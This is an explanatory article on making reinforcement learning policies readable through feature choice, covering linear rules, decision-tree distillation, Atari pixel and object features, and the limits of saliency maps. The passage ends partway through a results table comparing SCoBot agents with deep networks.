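# Choosing Features That Make Reinforcement Learning Policies Readable

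## Policies, features and what makes a policy readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Such programs play video games and control simulated robots, and most of them choose their actions with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A person who inspects the network sees little besides these numbers. Some researchers therefore replace it with a rule that a person can read, such as a short formula, a small tree of yes/no tests, or a few lines of code. Whether anyone understands the rule depends a great deal on its inputs. A formula is easier to understand when its inputs are the speed of a ball and the position of a paddle than when they are pixels.

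### Agent, reward and policy

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, the introductory guide to a software library of practice tasks, describes their interaction as a loop. The agent receives an observation and selects an action, the environment returns a reward and the next observation, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, and the *observation* is the information about the state that the agent receives, which may be incomplete.

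MountainCar, a small task that goes back to Andrew Moore's 1990 thesis, has all of these parts. A car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the agent observes two numbers, the car's position (from -1.2 to 0.6, with the flag at 0.5) and its velocity (from -0.07 to 0.07, negative meaning leftward). It has three actions: push left, don't push, push right. Counting these as -1, 0 and 1, the car moves as follows:

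- new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × push − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
- new position = position + new velocity

The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill. At position 0, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0025 at every step and a full push to the right adds only 0.001, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed.

The agent receives a reward of -1 at each step, and the episode stops after 200 steps if the car has not arrived. The *return* is the total reward, so a car that needs 110 steps gets a return of -110 and one that never arrives gets -200. Many definitions also discount later rewards, multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given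 policy. One push in the wrong direction usually delays a MountainCar agent by a few steps, so the Q-values of its three actions are close together in most states. Other tasks have states where one wrong action loses all the reward that would have followed.

A *feature* is a number or yes/no value computed from the observation and given to the policy. MountainCar needs no computed features because its two observed numbers already describe the whole state.

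### Linear rules, trees and programs

A linear rule computes one score per action, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and picks the action with the highest score. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for MountainCar:

- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
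- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

When the car is at position -0.5, close to the valley floor, and moving right at 0.02, the scores are about -0.53, -0.08 and 0.60, so the agent pushes right. With the velocity reversed to -0.02, they are about 0.71, -0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. The nine numbers amount to a rule familiar from riding a swing, which is to push in the direction you are moving.

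That paraphrase slightly oversimplifies the policy, and the formula is short enough that a reader can see where. Subtracting the left score from the right one shows that right beats left whenever the velocity exceeds about 0.044 × position + 0.013. At position -0.5, the switch therefore happens at a velocity of -0.009 rather than zero. A car at rest anywhere in the starting zone gets a push to the right, which starts it swinging. The policy chooses "don't push" only when the car is already moving right fast.

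The comparison also shows that the rule pushes left on the far slope at position 0.3 with velocity 0.01, although by the equations of motion above, a steady push to the right would carry the car to the flag in about 25 steps. The car may never enter that state while following this rule, but a reader can find the flaw with a pocket calculator, which is much of the point of a readable policy.

A *decision tree* is a set of nested tests. *MAVIPER* (2022), a paper on tree policies for several agents at once, defines it as a model that repeatedly splits the input space at a cutoff value of one feature; the end points, or leaves, hold the actions. A tree for MountainCar could begin by testing whether the velocity is below zero. Each test uses only one feature, so a tree can only approximate a slanted boundary like the one above with a staircase of cuts, which is one reason trees can grow long.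 In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) built trees for MountainCar with up to 340 leaves. They suspect that their tree-growing method does not penalise needless splits, since some neighbouring leaves hold the same action.

The third form is a *program*. It includes the other two, since a few if-statements can express a linear rule or a tree, but it also allows policies that are neither. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) describes its policy as a list of blocks of the form "if the state is close to this example state, do that action", though the actual policy smoothly blends the actions of nearby examples. Ten example states were enough for a simulated four-legged robot with 28 inputs to walk.

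### Copying a neural network into a small rule

Small rules are often hard to train directly, so researchers commonly train a neural network (the teacher) first and then fit a simple policy (the surrogate) to imitate it. This is called *distillation*. One method is to record the teacher at work and fit the surrogate to its actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this goes wrong. One mistake can take the surrogate into situations the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to copy and makes further mistakes. If the surrogate errs with probability ε at each step on the teacher's route, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a 200-step episode, that is up to 40 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound.

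Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the surrogate act. The teacher labels each state the surrogate visits with the action the teacher would have taken there, and the surrogate trains again on these examples and all the earlier ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the teacher's role as deciding whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. After some rounds, the examples cover the states the surrogate actually reaches.

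DAgger treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, add the teacher's Q-values. Their method, VIPER, draws training examples in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from state s and the minimum runs over all actions a. The weight is large where the worst action would be very costly and near zero where nothing much depends on the choice, so a small tree spends its few tests on the states that matter. In the video game Pong, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes (tests and leaves together), and the smallest DAgger tree had 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best possible trade between size and return.

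The weighting matters because agreement with the teacher is a poor stand-in for return, which measures how well a policy performs. Bastani and colleagues construct a small maze in which one policy departs from the teacher in a single state and earns no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports a milder case in LunarLander, a task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. Its tree chose the teacher's action in 78.0% of states and a linear rule (logistic regression) did so in 73.0%, yet the tree earned 45.6% of the teacher's return and the linear rule earned 198.4%.

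### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

Readability is harder to define than return. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a test called *simulatability*, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton notes that this test has two versions, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work of computing one output, because size may grow much faster than that work. Someone may want to follow one decision or to read the whole policy.

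Following one decision in a tree can be much easier than reading the whole tree. Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to a depth of 16, so any single decision takes at most 16 comparisons, whether the tree has 769 nodes or 7,967. Reading the whole policy means going through 384 tests in the smaller tree and 3,983 in the larger. With a linear rule, following one decision already means reading the whole policy, because every decision uses every weight. In a large comparison of policy types, Kohler and colleagues measure the two kinds of readability separately, using the time a policy takes to compute an action for the first and its size in bytes for the second.

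Lipton leaves "reasonable time" to the reader's judgement but argues that human limits keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. On this view, no type of model is inherently readable, and a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

Being able to read a whole tree can help people correct its faults. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. An automatic solver then found a failure that had not occurred in those games. If the ball starts close to one side, the paddle can jitter back and forth and miss it. The researchers examined that case and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added one test at the top of the tree and proved that the corrected version never loses.

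### A short rule needs inputs that mean something

Simulatability concerns the calculation, which a person can carry out perfectly without knowing what it is about. Lipton's separate requirement of *decomposability* is that each input, parameter and step should have an intuitive explanation, such as a tree node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This rules out even small models if their features are anonymous. Both terms are still in use, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by them.

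Qian and colleagues applied one method to inputs of both sorts, so the two can be compared directly. For LunarLander, the features are physical quantities. One path through their tree checks that the vertical velocity is at most -0.05, that the angular velocity is at most 0.02, and that the vertical velocity is at most -0.1, and ends at "fire main engine". The craft is falling, so the agent brakes. For the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, a neural network compresses the screen into an *embedding* of 16 numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning. A path for this game checks that F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97, and F11 is at most 20.08, and ends at "action 7".

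Both paths have three tests and are easy to follow, but the reader learns about the game only from the LunarLander path. When Qian and colleagues had a language model explain the Ms. Pac-Man path in plain English, it wrote that F13 had exceeded its threshold and the other two features had not. They list this loss of meaning as one of their method's limitations. They also cut the printed trees to a depth of three for legibility, but the returns they report are for the full trees. In Ms. Pac-Man, the full tree's return almost exactly matches that of two of their teachers. A reader would therefore need to check the full tree to know whether the rule is as short as it looks in print.

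A policy is readable only if its rule is short and its inputs mean something to the reader, and it can have either property without the other. Bastani and colleagues' tree for a simulated running robot takes physical measurements of the body as inputs and comes close to its teacher's return (4,014 against 4,189), but its 9,757 nodes make it too large for a person to read. Ringer and Tokic, who measure readability by counting leaves, concede that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one without them. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) likewise treat sparsity, the use of few inputs or terms, as only one component of interpretability.

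Weights can mislead even when each feature is clear. Lipton points out that the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model's inputs also indicate old age or a weak immune system. In the MountainCar rule, the velocity weight in the right-versus-left comparison is about 23 times the position weight. Most of that difference reflects the units, since velocity covers a range of 0.14 and position a range of 1.8. Across those ranges, velocity changes the comparison less than twice as much as position does.

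Akrour and colleagues make a related distinction between rules that are linear in the state and rules that are linear in features. Rules that are linear in features may perform better, but complicated transformations of the state make them harder to read. Their own policies became much harder to interpret when an optimiser adjusted the example states freely instead of picking them from situations the agent had visited. The list of examples did not get longer, but its entries were no longer recognisable situations.

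A designer can choose a policy's inputs separately from its rule. The Pong tree received the ball's position and velocity and a few quantities describing the paddle's movement, while the neural network that served as its teacher played from images. *ConceptTree* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, separates the two explicitly. One part learns meaningful inputs, and a decision tree then uses only those. Such inputs are hard to get. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier tree methods either needed people to design the features by hand or worked only on data that was already structured.

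Without that step, the agent has only the image. Image-based agents such as those of Qian and colleagues commonly receive four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 inputs. If the MountainCar rule kept its form but took these inputs instead of position and velocity, each action's score would need 28,224 weights instead of two, and the three actions together would need 84,672. At one weight per second, reading the policy once would take about 23 and a half hours. Following a single decision would be no quicker, since a linear rule uses all its weights every time. Removing most of the weights would shorten the rule but wouldn't give the remaining pixels a meaning. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it looks at only a few pixels.

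## Why linear models on pixels are hard to read and often fail

In a linear policy on pixels, the score of action a is

score(a) = b(a) + the sum over all pixels p of w(a, p) × x(p),

where x(p) is the brightness of pixel p, w(a, p) is its weight for that action, and b(a) is a constant. Such a policy can go wrong in several ways. There may be no set of weights that produces the right behaviour. Training may find weights that work only in situations like the ones it covered. Or the weights may work well and still tell a reader nothing. These problems are worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one can leave the others as they were or make them worse.

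### What a weighted sum of pixels can express

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Suppose the ball and the paddle each light up one pixel on a dark screen, and the ball never enters the paddle's column. A linear model can give each pixel in that column a weight of minus its height, and every other pixel a weight equal to its height. Dark pixels add nothing, so the weighted sum is the ball's height minus the paddle's. If the ball is at height 50 and the paddle is at 42, the sum is 8. If this sum is the score for "up" and its negative is the score for "down", the paddle follows the ball. Larger objects only need smaller weights. If the paddle covers 16 pixels, dividing its weights by 16 makes the sum use the height of its centre.

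A linear model on pixels can compute how far one object is above another, provided the two light up different pixels. An agent that receives several successive frames can compute the ball's speed the same way, by subtracting the ball's height in an older frame from its height in the newest.

But the model cannot test whether the two objects are level. Suppose the agent has to press a button when the ball is level with the paddle and leave it alone otherwise. Only two heights are needed to show the problem. Let u₁ and u₂ be the ball's contributions to the score at heights 1 and 2, and v₁ and v₂ the paddle's. Write f(1,2) for the score of pressing minus the score of not pressing when the ball is at height 1 and the paddle at height 2, so that f(1,2) = u₁ + v₂ + b. Then

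f(1,1) + f(2,2) = u₁ + u₂ + v₁ + v₂ + 2b = f(1,2) + f(2,1).

To press only when the objects are level, the agent needs both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative. A positive total cannot equal a negative one, so no amount of training will find weights that work. This is the exclusive-or problem, the standard example of a function that a linear classifier cannot represent.

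The obstacle disappears if "too high" and "too low" call for different actions. Suppose there is a third action, "stay", with a constant score of 0.5. When the ball and paddle are level, "up" and "down" both score 0, so the agent stays. When the ball is one pixel higher, "up" scores 1, so the agent moves up. Pong needs only this, so a linear model can in principle play it tolerably. The button is harder because the same action is correct when the ball is above or below the paddle and wrong when they are level.

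Linear models have the same difficulty choosing the nearer of two identical objects. Suppose a player moves along a row to collect the closer of two coins. With coins at positions 4 and 8, a player at 3 should go right and a player at 5 should go left. With coins at 2 and 6, a player at 3 should go left and a player at 5 should go right. The two situations that call for "right" together contain a player at 3, a player at 5, and coins at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The two that call for "left" contain exactly the same things. The weighted sums for the "right" situations therefore add up to the same total as those for the "left" situations, so no weights get all four cases right. If the player never moved, a linear rule could work by giving much larger weights to nearby pixels, but here which pixels are nearby depends on where the player is.

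### Positions missing from training

When ordinary gradient training corrects an error, it changes each weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel, so the weight of a dark pixel does not change. If the ball never crossed a pixel during training, that pixel's weight is still at its starting value, typically near zero. In the Pong example, a ball that reached such a pixel at height 50 would add almost nothing to the sum. The score for "up" would be about -42 instead of 8, and the paddle would move away from the ball.

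In a shooting game, for example, an agent whose features are tied to screen positions has to be hit by projectiles in one place after another before it learns that they are bad everywhere (Machado, 2016, *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL*).

Moving the camera causes similar trouble. The hand-set Pong weights would still work if the picture shifted vertically, since both heights would change by the same amount. But a sideways shift could move the paddle into a column whose weights were meant for the ball. The paddle's height would then count as positive, the score for "up" would be 50 + 42 = 92, and the paddle would move up wherever the ball was. Learned weights are more fragile, because even a vertical shift can move objects onto pixels that were never lit during training.

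### Weights that cannot be read one at a time

A real ball covers several pixels. If two neighbouring pixels always brighten together, only the sum of their weights affects the policy. Weights of 5 and 5 produce the same behaviour as 10 and 0, or 1,000 and -990. A reader would take the second pair to mean that one pixel is irrelevant, and the third to mean that it counts heavily against the action. In practice, neighbouring pixels match closely but not perfectly, so many very different sets of weights produce almost the same behaviour, and the starting values partly determine which set training reaches. In Lipton's flu example, too, a weight's meaning depended on what else was in the model.

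A reader could display all the weights at once as a picture. For the hand-set Pong rule, the picture would get brighter from bottom to top in every column except one, where it would get darker. This picture would be clear only because all the weights follow from a short description, "height of the ball minus height of the paddle", which is already a formula with two features.

### From screen positions to pairs of objects

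Researchers met all of these problems in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games that became a standard test for reinforcement learning. The screen measures 160 by 210 pixels and has 128 colours. Early linear agents used *Basic* features instead of raw pixels. These features divide the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and record which colours appear in each tile. That makes 28,672 yes/no features of the form "there is a red pixel in this region". They are coarser than pixels but still tied to positions, so they have the same problems.

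A feature set called *BASS* added every pair of Basic features, such as "red in this tile and green in that one". A linear rule can then fully represent the level test by giving a positive weight to each pair of tiles in the same row. But the agent has to learn each of these weights separately, so what it learns about being level at the top of the screen doesn't carry over to the bottom. With 128 colours there would also be more than 822 million pairs, so BASS used only eight colours, which gave 1,792 Basic features and 3,211,264 pairs.

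Talvitie and Bowling's 2015 paper *Pairwise Relative Offset Features for Atari 2600 Games* kept pairwise features but dropped absolute positions. Each feature names two colours and an offset, and its value is 1 if those colours occur at that offset from each other anywhere on the screen. For example, one feature detects white and green in the same row of tiles, five columns apart. Whatever the agent learns about that feature in one place applies everywhere on the screen. The policy is still a weighted sum of features, but the features are no longer weighted sums of pixels, because each one checks all positions for a match. Dropping the positions also made it practical to use the full palette, with 13,713,408 offset features.

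After 5,000 training episodes per game, these features had the best average score in 33 of the more than 50 games, while the next best of four older feature sets led in about seven. In Road Runner, the new features averaged 10,992 points and the runner-up averaged 67.7. But in Pong, where the offset between ball and paddle is nearly all that matters, the new features came last. A feature that ignores position on the screen cannot distinguish a green digit at the top from a green paddle, and Talvitie and Bowling suspected that the agent confused the paddles with the score display, which has the same colours.

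At least part of the earlier failure probably came from training. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) removed the duplicates from the same features (a white pixel left of a green one is also a green pixel right of a white one), and their agent won Pong by 20 to 15 on average. They also used different training settings, including fewer random actions and a stronger discount on later rewards.

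Talvitie and Bowling also tried adding simpler features that record only whether one colour is above, below, left of or right of another. These features are about as close to ordinary speech as the approach gets. Adding them did not significantly improve performance in the five games used to test them, but the detailed offsets were still present, so we can infer little about how the simpler features would do on their own.

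### Blob-PROST and its 115 million features

DQN, a deep neural network that estimates Q-values from four successive frames, was the first program to reach human-level scores across many Atari games. Its network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the screen. Liang and colleagues wanted to know how much of DQN's success came from what it had learned about each game and how much from assumptions its designers had built in. They identified three such assumptions (patterns matter wherever they occur, recent frames matter, and objects are small clumps of pixels) and added them one at a time to a linear agent.

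Offsets within one screen solved the first. For the second, they added offsets in time, which compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier, such as "a yellow pixel was two tiles above where the green pixel is now". For the third, they replaced pixels with *blobs*, regions of a single colour. To avoid splitting one object into many blobs, their method treats pixels of the same colour within a 6 × 6 square as connected. A blob's position is the centre of the smallest box around it, recorded on a finer grid of 40 × 30 tiles. The resulting features are called Blob-PROST, where PROST stands for pairwise relative offsets in space and time.

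| Feature set | What it adds | Possible features | Average score in Pong | Average score in Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PROS | Offsets within one screen | 6,885,440 | 10.9 | 7.1 |
| B-PROST | Offsets from five frames earlier | 20,598,848 | 18.9 | 15.0 |
| Blob-PROST | Blobs in place of pixels | 114,702,400 | 20.1 | 46.7 |

The Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, with a maximum of 21. Adding time raised the average score in 40 of 49 games. Blobs helped less consistently, and in Asterix they lowered the average from 8,929 to 4,401, perhaps because the method merged separate objects.

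Blob-PROST came close to DQN. Its median run out of 24 beat DQN's published score in 21 of 49 games, and in three more the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because DQN's developers used a single run per game and reported the best network found during training. Liang and colleagues judged their agent competitive but probably slightly worse overall. Blob-PROST did badly in games such as Breakout, where the layout of the whole screen matters, because a list of pairs captures that layout poorly.

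*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) repeated the comparison more rigorously, with 60 games, five runs of DQN and 24 of the linear agent. A quarter of the time, the games repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one, which defeats agents that merely memorise a sequence of moves. DQN did better in as many games as the linear agent did. Early in training, after 10 million frames, DQN was ahead in fewer than a fifth of the games. DQN is an old baseline, and Machado noted at the end of 2016 that its successors already scored higher. The experiments still show that linear policies had been failing in Atari largely because of their inputs, and that better inputs closed most of the gap to a deep network of the time.

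These features did not make the policy readable. There are 114,702,400 of them, each with one weight per action, so a game that uses all 18 joystick actions could have just over two billion weights. Most of the features never occur in a given game, but those that do are still too many for anyone to read through.

To follow one decision, a reader needs only the weights of the features that are not 0, because the others drop out of the sum. Liang and colleagues counted as few as six blobs in a Pong frame. Six blobs can activate at most 6 position features, 21 offsets within the screen and 36 offsets in time, so a reader could check a decision in such a frame by adding up at most 63 weights per action. Battle Zone has up to 412 blobs in a frame, which raises the upper limit to about 255,000 weights per action.

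Each feature also has a meaning that can be stated in one sentence, unlike an embedding. But that sentence describes colours and tiles, so the reader has to work out whether a green blob is the paddle or the score. Later work used the features to improve performance rather than to make policies readable. For example, Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for reaching screens whose features it had rarely encountered.

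### Linear rules on physical measurements

The MountainCar rule, with its nine numbers, shows how different a linear policy is when its inputs are position and velocity instead of pixels. Robots provide larger examples, because their sensors report joint angles and speeds directly. In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) cite 2017 work by Rajeswaran and colleagues in which linear policies did surprisingly well on simulated control tasks, but Wabartha and Pineau consider such policies too inflexible for harder tasks. Linear rules can also work on numbers that a neural network has extracted from an image, as in the driving agent of *World Models*, but those numbers have no names.

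With physical inputs, a rule that is linear in the heights of the ball and paddle has the form αi + βj + b, where i and j are the two heights. This is a special case of the sum u + v + b in the derivation above, so the rule cannot test whether the ball and paddle are level either. It can express less than the pixel model, which can assign any value to each height. Its advantages are that each object's weight applies at all heights, including those missing from training, and that the weight has a meaning.

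The expressiveness problem needs a separate solution. One option is to add the missing quantity as a feature, such as the distance between ball and paddle regardless of direction. Another is to use a *piecewise linear* policy, which switches between several linear rules, such as one for when the ball is above the paddle and another for when it is below.

Most neural networks are piecewise linear, but they have far too many pieces to read. Wabartha and Pineau found that even a small network policy used a different linear rule at about 950 of the 1,000 steps in a run. Their HyperCombinator limits the number of rules. A neural network uses the state to pick one rule from a fixed list, and that rule alone computes the action from the physical variables. On a collection of simulated robot tasks, the average score was 0.81 with 8 rules and 0.85 with 64, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network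 trained with the same algorithm (soft actor-critic). With 8 rules, the policy was at most 3% worse than the ordinary network in 57% of the tasks.

Having so few rules makes some behaviour visible. A simulated running robot cycled through its rules in time with its stride. In a maze, a four-legged robot alternated between two rules to walk straight and between two others to turn. In the mazes, however, the restricted policies needed more training than the ordinary network and failed more often.

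The greater weakness is the switch, the network that picks the rule, which has three layers of 1,024 units in the robot tasks and which nobody can read. A reader can see exactly how the chosen rule turns joint angles into a movement, but not why the policy chose that rule. The printed weights can mislead, because a variable with zero weight in the current rule may have determined which rule applies. Wabartha and Pineau accept this and describe their policy as interpretable only once the choice of rule is given.

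### Pixel heatmaps for deep networks

Another response is to keep the deep network and measure which pixels affect its output. The result is a heatmap laid over the screen, called a *saliency map*. The simplest version shows how much the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. For a linear policy, these responses are the weights, so the map shows the whole policy. For a piecewise-linear network, they are the weights of the piece in use at that moment. If image networks switch pieces as often as the small network above, the map describes a linear pixel model that lasts for about one frame.

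Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps hard to interpret and replaced the small change with a blur. Blurring the ball in Pong, for instance, gives the network less precise information about where the ball is. They blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again, and take half the squared difference between the old and new action scores as the importance of that patch. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction produces the map.

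Saliency maps can show that a network depends on something it shouldn't. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on screens with extra pixels along the top that showed an expert's next move, and others with meaningless pixels in the same place. The two groups' play looked the same, but the maps for the first group highlighted the hints. Of 31 students who watched both kinds of agent play Breakout, 35.5% picked the agent trained without hints as more robust from plain video, and 58.1% did after seeing the maps.

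A hint pixel is an easy case, though, because its location shows what it is used for. If a map highlights a ball and a paddle, the network may be steering towards the ball, steering away from it, or testing whether the two are level, since all three need the same pixels. Greydanus and colleagues found that when their Pong agent set up its winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. That may be right, but the map shows only that blurring the ball made little difference at that moment.

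Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers test such conclusions. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then ran their own tests on versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score and let the game redraw the screen.

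Their first test examined the famous claim that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it. The map highlighted the tunnel. If the agent had a general notion of a tunnel, the highlight should have moved with the bricks when the experimenters shifted them sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. The convolutional network's apparent response to tunnels depended heavily on one part of the screen, much like a weight in a linear pixel model, which is tied to one position.

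The other game was Amidar, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways, for example by freezing it or by replacing it with random values. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by widely varying amounts, but the highlight on the score stayed nearly the same. The score did matter to the agent, as the map suggested, but the map did not show how.

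The last test bears most directly on the choice of features. On the saliency maps, enemies seemed to light up as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent was tracking their distance. But over 1,000 frames, there was no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its highlight. When the experimenters moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were between -0.063 and 0.039, effectively zero. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Their results show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong, but not how often, because they studied only one type of agent in two games.

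*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a study in which agents' maps came to resemble human visual attention as training went on. This is encouraging, but two players can look at similar places and still play very differently.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to the criticism more directly. They add up the highlight within each object, which reduces a map to the shares on the ball, paddle, bricks and score, and then test these shares against behaviour. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and a variant of it, QR-DQN, ended up with about 60% of the highlight on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the experimenters changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training,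 while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. This weakness could not be seen from QR-DQN's return on the normal game, which was about as high as that of A2C and PPO.

This is better evidence than a heatmap alone, and part of the improvement comes from replacing thousands of pixels with a few named objects. But someone has to supply those objects. Beylier and colleagues need labels marking which pixels belong to the ball and which to the paddle, and they acknowledge that a list of objects may still miss velocities and relations such as distances.

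## Objects and the relations between them

An object-based policy receives a list of the objects on the screen, a few properties of each, and quantities computed from those properties, rather than the image itself. Overlapping teams around Quentin Delfosse at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran most of the experiments with such policies in Atari games. They also wrote the software that lists the objects, built several of the agents that use it, and made most of the altered games for testing those agents.

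### From a frame of Pong to an action

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) lists the objects in one frame of Pong. They are a ball of 2 by 4 pixels at (76, 78), two paddles of 4 by 15 pixels at (25, 76) and (145, 91), and the two scores at the top of the screen. The agent controls the right-hand paddle, and the second coordinate is measured downward from the top of the screen.

Subtracting coordinates gives relational features. The agent's paddle is 91 − 78 = 13 pixels lower than the ball and 91 − 76 = 15 pixels lower than the opponent's paddle. Either difference would be a reason for the agent to move up.

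A small tree turns features like these into an action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, print one that scores 15.5 out of a possible 21. With "up" and "down" in place of the game's joystick names, it reads:

```
if paddle.y - ball.y <= -0.59:
    if ball.x <= -0.61: up
    else if paddle.y - ball.y <= -0.81: down
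    else: stay
else:
    if ball.x <= 0.05:
        if opponent.y <= 0.25: down
        else: up
    else if ball.x - ball.y > -0.20 and paddle.y - ball.y > -0.43: up
    else: stay
```

The program uses rescaled coordinates instead of pixels. Suppose the ball has crossed into the agent's half, with ball.x at 0.9, ball.y at -0.3 and paddle.y at 0.4. The paddle is 0.7 below the ball, so the top test fails. The ball is not in the left half, so the test of ball.x against 0.05 fails too. In the last test, 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 exceeds -0.20 and 0.7 exceeds -0.43, so the paddle moves up towards the ball.

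The thresholds are harder to interpret than the features. When the ball is near the agent's side, the paddle generally moves down if the difference is at most -0.81, stays put if it is between -0.81 and -0.43, and moves up if it is higher. One would expect the range where the paddle stays put to be around zero. Perhaps the rescaling shifted the ball's and the paddle's coordinates by different amounts, in which case a reader has to undo the rescaling before judging the thresholds.

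### The bottlenecks in SCoBots

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the whole policy into readable stages. Their agents are called SCoBots, for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A *concept bottleneck* is a design in which the policy sees only features with a stated meaning and never the raw image. SCoBots have two in a row:

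frames → objects and their properties → relations → action

An object detector lists the objects, a fixed set of hand-written functions computes the relations between them, and an action selector chooses the action. The action selector can also receive object properties directly. Because it receives nothing else, anything that influences the action must appear among the named features.

The properties are an object's class (such as "ball"), current and previous position, size, orientation and colour. The functions are as follows:

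| Function | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Distance | Horizontal and vertical distance between two objects |
| Euclidean distance | Straight-line distance between two objects |
| Trajectory | The point on one object's path that is nearest to another object |
| Centre | The midpoint between two objects |
| Speed and velocity | How fast an object moves, without and with its direction |
| Colour | The everyday name of an object's colour |
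| Closest objects | Only the k objects nearest to the player |

Delfosse and colleagues call all of these relations, although speed, velocity and colour concern a single object.

The functions produce far more features than a game needs when applied to every object and every pair of objects, so a person can delete properties or whole functions, restrict a function to certain pairs, and remove redundant joystick actions. In Boxing, Delfosse and colleagues kept only classes, positions and distances. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, they added speeds and limited the list to the four closest objects. They kept the trajectory function only in Tennis, and did not keep colours or straight-line distances in any of the nine games. These choices depend on the designers' knowledge of each game, since they removed whatever they considered unimportant.

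The action selector starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. Delfosse and colleagues train it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and then use VIPER to distil it into a decision tree. A reader can follow the tree's path for any frame. In one frame of Skiing, the agent steers right because its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

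The relations matter more for the tree than for the network. Without them, the tree versions got worse in six of the nine games and the network versions in only one. A network can subtract one position from another in its first layer, whereas a tree has to approximate "the ball is above the paddle" with a series of cuts, each on a single position. Supplying the difference as a feature replaces those cuts with one test, which is also closer to how a person would describe the situation.

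The exception for networks was Seaquest, a submarine game. It was also the only game for which the human pruning had removed every relation. That pruning may have gone too far, although the pruned agent still scored more than twice as much as the unpruned one.

### Scores against deep networks

Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent on 20 million frames and averaged the results over three runs. "Guided" means a person pruned the features and, in some games, added rewards.

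| Game | Deep network | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
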